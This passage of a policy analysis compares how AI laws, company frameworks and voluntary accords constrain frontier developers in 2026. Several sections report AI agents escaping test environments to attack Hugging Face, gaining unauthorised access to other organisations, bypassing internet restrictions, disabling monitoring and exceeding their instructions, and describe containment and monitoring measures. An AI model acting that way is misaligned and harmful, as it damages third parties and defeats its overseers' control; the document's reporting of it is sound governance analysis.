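Four months is a short time, and the Commission had never promised quick punishment. In its guidance, it prefers dialogue and keeps its formal powers in reserve, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Enforcement may follow the pattern of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission has supervised platforms under that law since April 2023 and has reached 20 preliminary findings of a breach. It has fined three companies (Temu, AliExpress and X) a total of €870 million, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It also dropped a case against Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, made concessions. A provider that breaks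 the AI Act will probably face several rounds of questions and have a chance to settle before any fine.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, thinks the Commission should move faster. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), she says the first three to six months will probably set the tone for years. If she is right, the Commission has until about February 2027 to set it. American political pressure may slow the Commission down. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another digital law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

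The small size of the AI Office's evaluation unit is another constraint. The Commission is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and has opened channels for reporting breaches. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for engineers and other insiders, and a separate one for companies that build products on someone else's model. These channels may matter more than hiring more inspectors, because an employee can know about a skipped test that officials wouldn't think to ask about.

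### Market access and its limits

The European Commission can make compliance a condition of selling in Europe, but it can't send inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou as it could in Paris. A foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU, who must answer the Commission's requests. The August requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and Arab48 reports that Chinese firms were among them.

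A company's incentive to comply with European rules depends on how much it earns in Europe. Suppose complying costs a developer €50 million a year. It will stay and comply if it makes €600 million in annual profit from European customers, but if it makes €10 million, it will leave unless it hopes to grow. People elsewhere may also benefit when a developer stays, because it makes little sense to test a model for Europeans and then release an untested copy to Americans.

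A company that leaves the EU market, or never enters it, escapes the Act and need not change its behaviour elsewhere. Open weights make that boundary harder to police, because the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a published model, but copies will remain on other people's computers.

The Act has another gap because it excludes systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells the same model to an army and to the public still has to comply for the public version, but the Commission cannot regulate how the army uses the model.

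The EU's AI Act applies less clearly to models that a developer uses only inside the company. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market when its provider builds it into a system for its own use. The exception for purely internal processes that affect nobody's rights does not cover systemic-risk models. But the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the Union, so a Californian developer whose unreleased model writes code on servers in California seems to be outside the law, even if that model is the most capable in the world.

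The escaped agents have started a dispute over whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally found a way onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, although not testing in real-world conditions, and that specialists therefore doubt whether it covers these incidents. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but argues that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

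The official's reading is sensible policy, since a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the attacking model was for sale. Its legal basis is less certain. The Commission could argue that a test becomes a test in real-world conditions when it reaches a live company, but the developers never intended to run one. No court has decided the question, so OpenAI and Anthropic have reason to answer politely for now and object only if the Commission fines them.

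### Postponement instead of repeal

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744 in Prabhakar and colleagues' survey) moved that date to 2 December 2027. The Omnibus also moved the start date for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

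These duties remain law, but they start 16 months late, and until then a job applicant in Madrid cannot rely on the rights they create. The delay was defensible because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were unfinished. But it rewarded companies that had waited over those that had spent money preparing for August 2026, and fewer may prepare early next time. Uuk reports that the Commission is still consulting, until 15 January 2027, on a template that certain users of high-risk systems will need to assess the effect on people's rights.

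The amendment also made the Act stricter in one respect by adding the ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. The Brussels Times gives the maximum fine for companies as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. An amendment can therefore strengthen one part of a statute while weakening another, and legislators may accept the weakening to get the stricter rules they want.

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and the changes took effect 250 days later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. Passing the Omnibus required a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 member governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The American rule that eased H200 exports took 38 days and did not require a vote in Congress.

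A statute is clearly harder to change than an executive rule, but its protections are slightly less secure than this suggests. Postponing a duty takes as many votes as abolishing it, but a legislator who would be embarrassed to abolish protection for job applicants can still vote to give companies more time to comply. A regulator can also leave a statute unenforced without a vote.

### American state laws

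The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so states have written their own. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both regulate frontier developers. They use the same thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, but The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* shows that they differ in how quickly developers must report safety incidents.

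| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, register with the state, submit risk summaries |
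| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York shortens its deadline to 24 hours when an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally, an area the EU has left uncertain. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state currently expects these summaries every quarter. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

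For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the EU's maximum penalty is €1.2 billion, roughly 400 times New York's $3 million. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit by an attorney general is embarrassing. But $3 million alone won't deter a developer that expects to earn $100 million by releasing a model a month early.

The state laws also punish a narrower range of misconduct. *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, from the New York Governor's Office, describes penalties for failing to submit required reports and for making false statements. Neither state can order a dangerous model off the market, as the Commission can. Governor Kathy Hochul is considering requiring emergency shutdown mechanisms, which would come closer to that power, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

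Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 with requirements similar to California's. From 2028 it also requires annual audits by independent experts, which makes it a real counterpart to the invented audit law in the table of six provisions. The audits matter because outsiders can't easily check a safety report. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders objecting that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves.

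California's SB 813 relies on a reward instead of a penalty. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and a developer that obtained it would have a defence if sued over injury or damage caused by the model. That could attract developers who fear large damages claims, but it would do little to restrain a reckless company that thinks nobody could prove its model caused the harm. Certifiers would also be tempted to be lenient, because they would compete for business from the companies they judge.

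Amendments weakened parts of New York's law before it took effect. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Hochul negotiated the amendments as a condition of signing it. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, they replaced a threshold based on computing costs with the revenue threshold and lowered the penalties, but also set up the oversight office. The law may well be stronger in practice with smaller fines and an office to run it than with larger fines and no office.

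### Washington's attempt to override the states

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

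An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself cancel a state law. Congress can override state law, as can an agency acting on authority from Congress, and a court can strike down a state law that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, made this argument in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025), within days of the order. He also recalls that the Senate had already voted down a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. The vote was 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

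The administration set up the task force in January 2026 but was slow to do the rest. By May, both the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws and two other agencies' planned actions had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Butler's group replied that the agency had no such authority.

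Colorado is the best evidence that the campaign had some effect. Its 2024 act required safeguards against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Butler's group objecting that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. But Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it, so Colorado might have weakened it anyway.

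The White House has also asked Congress to act, proposing in its March 2026 framework that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, large developers would have had to hire independent auditors every six months and risked penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A single breach lasting 100 days could therefore cost $100 million, over 30 times New York's maximum for a repeated violation. A company's lobbyists might still prefer the draft because it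 would replace several sets of rules with one.

Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the New York and Illinois laws. But after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Trahan proposed overriding only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and may proceed without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

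At the start of December 2026, the states' frontier laws were intact. Congress had not overridden them, and neither the task force nor the Federal Trade Commission had won a court ruling that did. The new Congress meets in January and seems more likely to set a national minimum than to abolish the state laws, though a bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to overcome his veto.

### Japan, South Korea and China

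Japan's AI Promotion Act gives officials no power to fine a company, so its force depends on how much companies mind being publicly named. Japanese companies may mind a lot, but a foreign developer with few Japanese customers has less to fear.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and requires large foreign companies to appoint a Korean representative. Officials can investigate a company and order it to correct a breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. For a frontier developer, an order would matter far more than a fine of that size.

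The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the country's main rules on generative AI in 2023, relying on existing laws. The rules are not strictly statutes, but they give officials more control over releases than the EU AI Act does. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service capable of influencing public opinion, and officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The EU, by contrast, lets a provider release its model and reviews it afterwards.

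This power serves aims that many people outside China would reject, including control of political speech. The Chinese rules also exempt models that developers don't offer to the public, which leaves much the same gap for internal use as in Europe. Whether a country has an "AI law" is a poor guide to enforcement, since Japan has a statute but cannot fine anyone under it, while Chinese agencies can keep a product off the market under rules that no legislature voted on.

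### Is legislation too slow for AI?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It could not fine model providers until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Critics of AI legislation conclude that a law written at that pace will regulate the previous generation of technology. They expect developers to spend money on duties that no longer address the main danger, while legislators think they have dealt with it.

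Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, used the same concern about speed to defend state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he objected to the proposed three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Fifty legislatures can try different approaches, and one may respond to a new danger while Congress is still debating. Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, replied on the same panel that inconsistent state rules could be too expensive for smaller businesses and drive some services out of certain states.

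The usual reply to the wider objection is that officials can update the details, as they can with South Korea's compute threshold. Such thresholds do go out of date. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take

10²⁵ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴

in two years, and would drop out of the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk without becoming any safer. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law, unless Parliament or the member governments object. The Commission can also designate a particular model below the threshold as a systemic risk. New York gives its financial regulator the power to write detailed rules, and California requires a state department to recommend updated definitions every year.

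Delegation has already let the AI Office make inquiries quickly. It sent its first requests three weeks after its powers began and followed up on the summer's incidents in early November. The Commission could ask about an attack on Hugging Face without legislators having to foresee it. Virkkunen has defended the Act on similar grounds, pointing out that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

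But officials can update only the parts of a law that the legislature lets them change. They can lower a threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴, but they cannot delete the exemption for testing before release, which now looks like the Act's most awkward provision. Its drafters evidently assumed that a model would stay in its test environment. Removing the exemption would probably take another amendment and months of negotiation, as the Omnibus did. The objection is therefore weak for a law's numbers and deadlines but fairly strong for its basic categories.

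A drawback of fast rules is that companies know an agency can withdraw them just as quickly. Even so, an executive rule is the better first response to a danger that may arrive within months. A legislature can replace it with a statute once people understand the danger well enough to write categories that will last.

### How the statutes score so far

Regulators have so far used little of their enforcement power. The Commission has asked questions and received answers, but nobody yet knows whether it would order a popular model off the European market. Edwin Weijdema of Veeam, a software company, told Help Net Security that he expects such corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that companies should fear them more. Orders do seem the greater threat to a developer whose European customers would switch to a rival during a three-month suspension. California's law,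 which carries smaller penalties, has been in force for almost a year. New York hadn't begun enforcing its law by December 2026, although its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November.

All the leading American developers, which are among the companies that matter most for catastrophic risk, have revenue or customers that bring them under at least one of these laws. The laws cover less of what is done by Chinese developers with little business in Europe or America, and less of the work that any developer keeps inside the company. From 2027, New York's quarterly summaries may reveal something about this internal work, but only what developers choose to write down.

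Legislators can delay or weaken a law after passing it. They postponed the EU's high-risk duties days before they were due to apply, Colorado replaced its act before it took effect, and New York cut its penalties before any company had to comply. Laws seem to be most vulnerable between the vote and the start date, when companies can describe the cost of compliance in detail and nobody can yet point to a person the law has helped. SB 53 and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models got through that period. Repealing them now would not erase the training summaries and safety documents that companies have already published, but it would end the duty to keep those documents accurate, and companies would release new models without them.

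## Voluntary frameworks and company pledges

Frontier developers tested their models and published safety documents under voluntary frameworks before any statute required them to. These frameworks include pledges to governments, companies' own safety policies, and management standards that any organisation can adopt.

### How each form is meant to work

When companies make a pledge to a government, officials choose the subjects and executives sign. The pledge relies on publicity, because a company that breaks it embarrasses itself and annoys a government that may also be its customer or regulator. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until laws on the same subjects came into force.

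The White House's July commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a developer that stayed slightly behind the leaders had no obligations under them. In September, the White House changed the threshold to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model.

Sixteen companies made another set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. This group was more international and included Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. The strictest commitment was not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below limits it had set in advance.

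Company safety policies work on the same principle. For each danger, such as help with making biological weapons, the developer sets a capability threshold and promises to add safeguards before going further with any model that reaches it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. In the April 2025 edition, a "High" model needed safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one needed them during development as well. Setting the rules early should help because managers can think more calmly about a threshold before they have a finished model to sell. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have such a policy.

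Management standards are more general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and organisations can use as much of it as they like. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, has firmer requirements. A company that sells recruitment software, for example, can hire a certifier to check that it has put someone in charge of AI risks, assesses them regularly, keeps records and corrects failures. The certificate may help it win contracts from cautious employers.

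The certifier examines how the company manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe, so a company could document a bad decision thoroughly and keep its certificate. Still, these standards can influence ordinary businesses whose software affects job applicants, while frontier developers' pledges have little effect on those businesses. The standards' effect on AI is largely unmeasured.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

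Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored Apple and the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's own wording. For the commitment on risks to society, for example, they asked whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

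Wang and colleagues accepted as evidence only what companies had disclosed about themselves by 31 December 2024, including research papers, policies and the documents that accompany new models, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently answered all 30 questions for all 16 companies and backed each answer with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so this rate is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

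The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple came last with 13.3%.

| What companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Publish models' capabilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Study risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
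| Attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. Palantir accounts for the whole difference. Amazon and Google each scored one third on this commitment, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored two thirds, and the other companies apart from Palantir scored nothing. If Palantir also scored nothing, as the paper's introduction has it, the average is

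(2 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3) / 16 ≈ 16.7%.

If Palantir scored 100%, as the full results have it, the average rises to 22.9%. Weight security comes last either way.

The 92% score for labelling overstates how well the companies did, because half of them didn't make audio or image models and most of those got full marks anyway. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%, which would still be the best result in the table.

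A low score may reflect secrecy instead of neglect. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it guards its model weights. The study therefore can't show how many promises companies broke. A high score doesn't always mean good conduct either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

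The study provides even less evidence about leverage. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but these descriptions also help advertise the models. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. OpenAI and Anthropic's agreement to let a US government institute test their models is a more promising sign, because it had less obvious commercial value. None of the other 14 companies showed that it shared non-public information with the government.

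### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. The policy affected at least one release. In May 2025, as a precaution, the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. No one had yet shown that the model had reached the threshold for those safeguards.

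Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without the earlier promise to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Competition best explains why Anthropic weakened its policy. The framework can't explain the change, because it is what Anthropic changed. A safety incident would have been a reason to tighten the rules, and fear of regulation would have been a reason to keep a strong promise. But Anthropic had little to fear from Washington in February 2026, when the Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI.

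Anthropic's position has a serious argument behind it. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. Suppose a pause would save a developer €20 million in accident costs. It would cost €10 million in lost sales if the rival paused too, and €30 million if the rival carried on. With p for the chance that the rival pauses, the expected gain in millions is

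20 − 10p − 30(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

which is positive only if p is above 50%. A promise to pause is therefore easier to keep when rivals have made the same promise and seem to mean it.

But the new condition would work badly if every developer adopted it. At most one developer can have a significant lead over all the others, and in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest, nobody would have to pause. The condition is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which contain no exception for close races.

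Six months later, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. The obvious cause was that its models had broken into other organisations during tests. This was a much smaller step than the pause in the original policy, but it shows that a company can still pause after dropping a promise to do so.

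### Why OpenAI restricted and withheld its Astra models

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. Over the next ten weeks, it made four decisions that slowed its own work. Two of them concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

| Decision | What came before it | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|
| August: paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks | The incident |
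| Early September: released Astra with its strongest cyber capabilities limited to a few testers | OpenAI rated Astra Critical | The framework |
| Late September: paused training of its most capable models | An agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions | The incident |
| Late September: shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests found that the model exceeded its instructions | The tests, after a summer of incidents |

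The best evidence for the framework is the limits on Astra's cyber capabilities, described in Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI had committed in 2025 to stronger safeguards for any model at the Critical level, and it chose these limits even though many customers would pay for a model that finds security flaws. But the framework hadn't prevented the July attack. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework in the same few weeks that it was deciding what to do with Astra, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company was therefore relying mostly on its own judgement.

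Incidents explain the training pauses better than the framework does, because each pause came soon after an escape. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, linked the August pause to both the attack and the cyber threshold, so the framework may have contributed. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the September pause to a single agent that reached an outside chatbot.

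OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, even though delaying a model costs money. The monitoring it added after the attack also costs money, since it takes about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI held the model back because the agent didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. An agent that ignores its instructions is also a faulty product, and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. We don't know whether it would have shelved a model that did exactly what customers asked but was dangerous to outsiders.

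Fear of regulation probably influenced these decisions. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials met the leading developers at the White House in early August to discuss rules for frontier models. California didn't sue OpenAI over the attack until November, too late to have caused any of the decisions, though OpenAI's lawyers may well have expected a lawsuit.

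In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it paused training and held back models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A company's description of its own motives is weak evidence, but cancelling the launch was a real sacrifice. The incidents best explain when OpenAI acted, and the framework helps explain the form its restrictions took.

### The accord of September 2026

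The White House accord is one page long. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight that each company agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and use. They should also stop it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
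3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes Trump calling the unenforceable agreement "morally binding" and notes that the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. Under the agreement, the government doesn't appoint the auditor, and there is no common testing method. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards, which governments might eventually write into law.

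In June Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), interprets the accord as a turn towards lighter regulation. The firm adds that a federal task force created on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities about four months later.

When officials and the six companies met again on 3 December, more than two months after the signing, the companies had yet to do most of what they had agreed to do. The meeting set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their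 board committees meet by the same day.

OpenAI had already agreed to outside assessments by four AI safety research groups, which it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will test whether models, including some unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

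In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI's assessors have much less than that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo, one of the assessors, can speak to, and may withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but other critics agree with the magazine. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessor groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for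 this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives OpenAI credit for choosing credible assessors without being forced to. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but falls short of Altman's pledge, and notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned only the accord. That criticism seems fair, because a company that has made two promises on the same subject can measure itself against the easier one. A modest agreement with the government can therefore give a company an excuse to retreat from a stronger promise of its own.

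### Are voluntary frameworks worth having?

Companies can act quickly. OpenAI announced its first training pause 28 days after disclosing the Hugging Face attack. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers six days later. The office's authority over tests of unreleased models is still in dispute, but developers can improve their own tests before that is settled.

Developers also know details that legislators don't. OpenAI now trains frontier models in virtual machines, cuts the whole cluster off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also measures how easily it can monitor each model, since a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch. A legislature could require "adequate containment", but it would struggle to write rules this specific or keep them up to date.

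Critics object that companies set their own tests and grade the results. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review decisions about risk, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI treats this as an aspiration.

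Outside evaluators are the obvious remedy, but they need time as well as access. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. A small audit team on a short visit could easily miss an important problem.

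A company can also rewrite its policy whenever it likes. Defenders reply that revisions can improve a policy, and OpenAI did tighten its requirements after July. A policy unchanged since 2023 would probably be of little use against a swarm of agents. But a threshold offers little protection if the developer can relax it just as its model gets close. A company could keep most of its flexibility to revise the policy by promising that any weakening will apply only to models it hasn't started to train.

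Competition makes voluntary pledges fragile. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so one careless company could lead others to relax their own requirements. A joint pledge should help, because each company has more reason to expect restraint from the others. The effect will be small unless auditors can confirm compliance.

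Voluntary pledges are also weak because companies can decline to sign them, and no Chinese developer signed the White House accord. Nolan reports that some smaller companies were unhappy that Washington had kept its voluntary rules for frontier models private, and a developer can't follow rules it hasn't seen. But the absence of many small companies matters less for frontier risks than it would for hiring software, because few companies train the most capable models.

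### Enforcement, reach and durability in practice

Enforcement is very weak. No regulator can fine a company for ignoring the accord or its own safety policy unless a separate law makes the promise binding. The closest thing to a penalty may come from the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law, and describes the hack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI says he has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

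Bonta also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, and he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he wins, breaking a public safety promise could become expensive, and companies might respond by promising less. They might also disclose less, since Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had disabled monitoring.

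Reach is the strong point, at least for the risk of a catastrophe caused by frontier AI. All five frontier developers in Epoch AI's explorer signed the accord, so six signatures, including Nvidia's, cover the whole group. Four of the five had made the 2023 commitments, xAI being the exception. Those four averaged 76.7% in the study by Wang and colleagues, so a rough estimate of the 2023 pledge's reach among the five is

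0.80 × 0.767 ≈ 0.61.

The true figure could be higher, because companies may have kept promises without saying so. Much of the 61% may also be things companies would have done anyway, which would add nothing to leverage. Still, Rost is right to include voluntary commitments in his comparison because they are what actually governs the most capable systems. The commitments restrain developers in China far less, and they do almost nothing for a job applicant whose prospective employer has signed no pledge.

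Voluntary commitments are generally not durable. The 2023 commitments are an exception, having outlived President Biden's executive order on AI because nobody cancelled them, but this means little when no official checks whether companies are keeping them. Some effects may last longer than the promises behind them, since OpenAI is unlikely to dismantle its isolated training systems soon after paying to build them. A decision to withhold a model is much easier to reverse. OpenAI can start selling GPT-6.1 Astra as soon as its own managers decide that the model meets the company's standards, and the accord does not require any outsider to agree.

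## Norm-setting: principles, summits and diplomatic dialogue

A developer that ignores its own safety policy has broken a promise. Norm-setting can also influence developers and governments that have made no such promise, as long as they care what others expect of them.

### How a norm changes conduct without penalties

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described three stages in the life of a norm in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). A norm emerges when campaigners persuade some governments that a familiar practice is unacceptable. Henry Dunant, for example, found thousands of untended wounded soldiers after a battle in 1859, and his campaign led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. A norm spreads once so many governments have accepted it that the rest worry about looking backward or isolated. In the last stage, internalisation, people follow the norm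 without thinking about it, as in democracies, where few people still debate whether women should vote.

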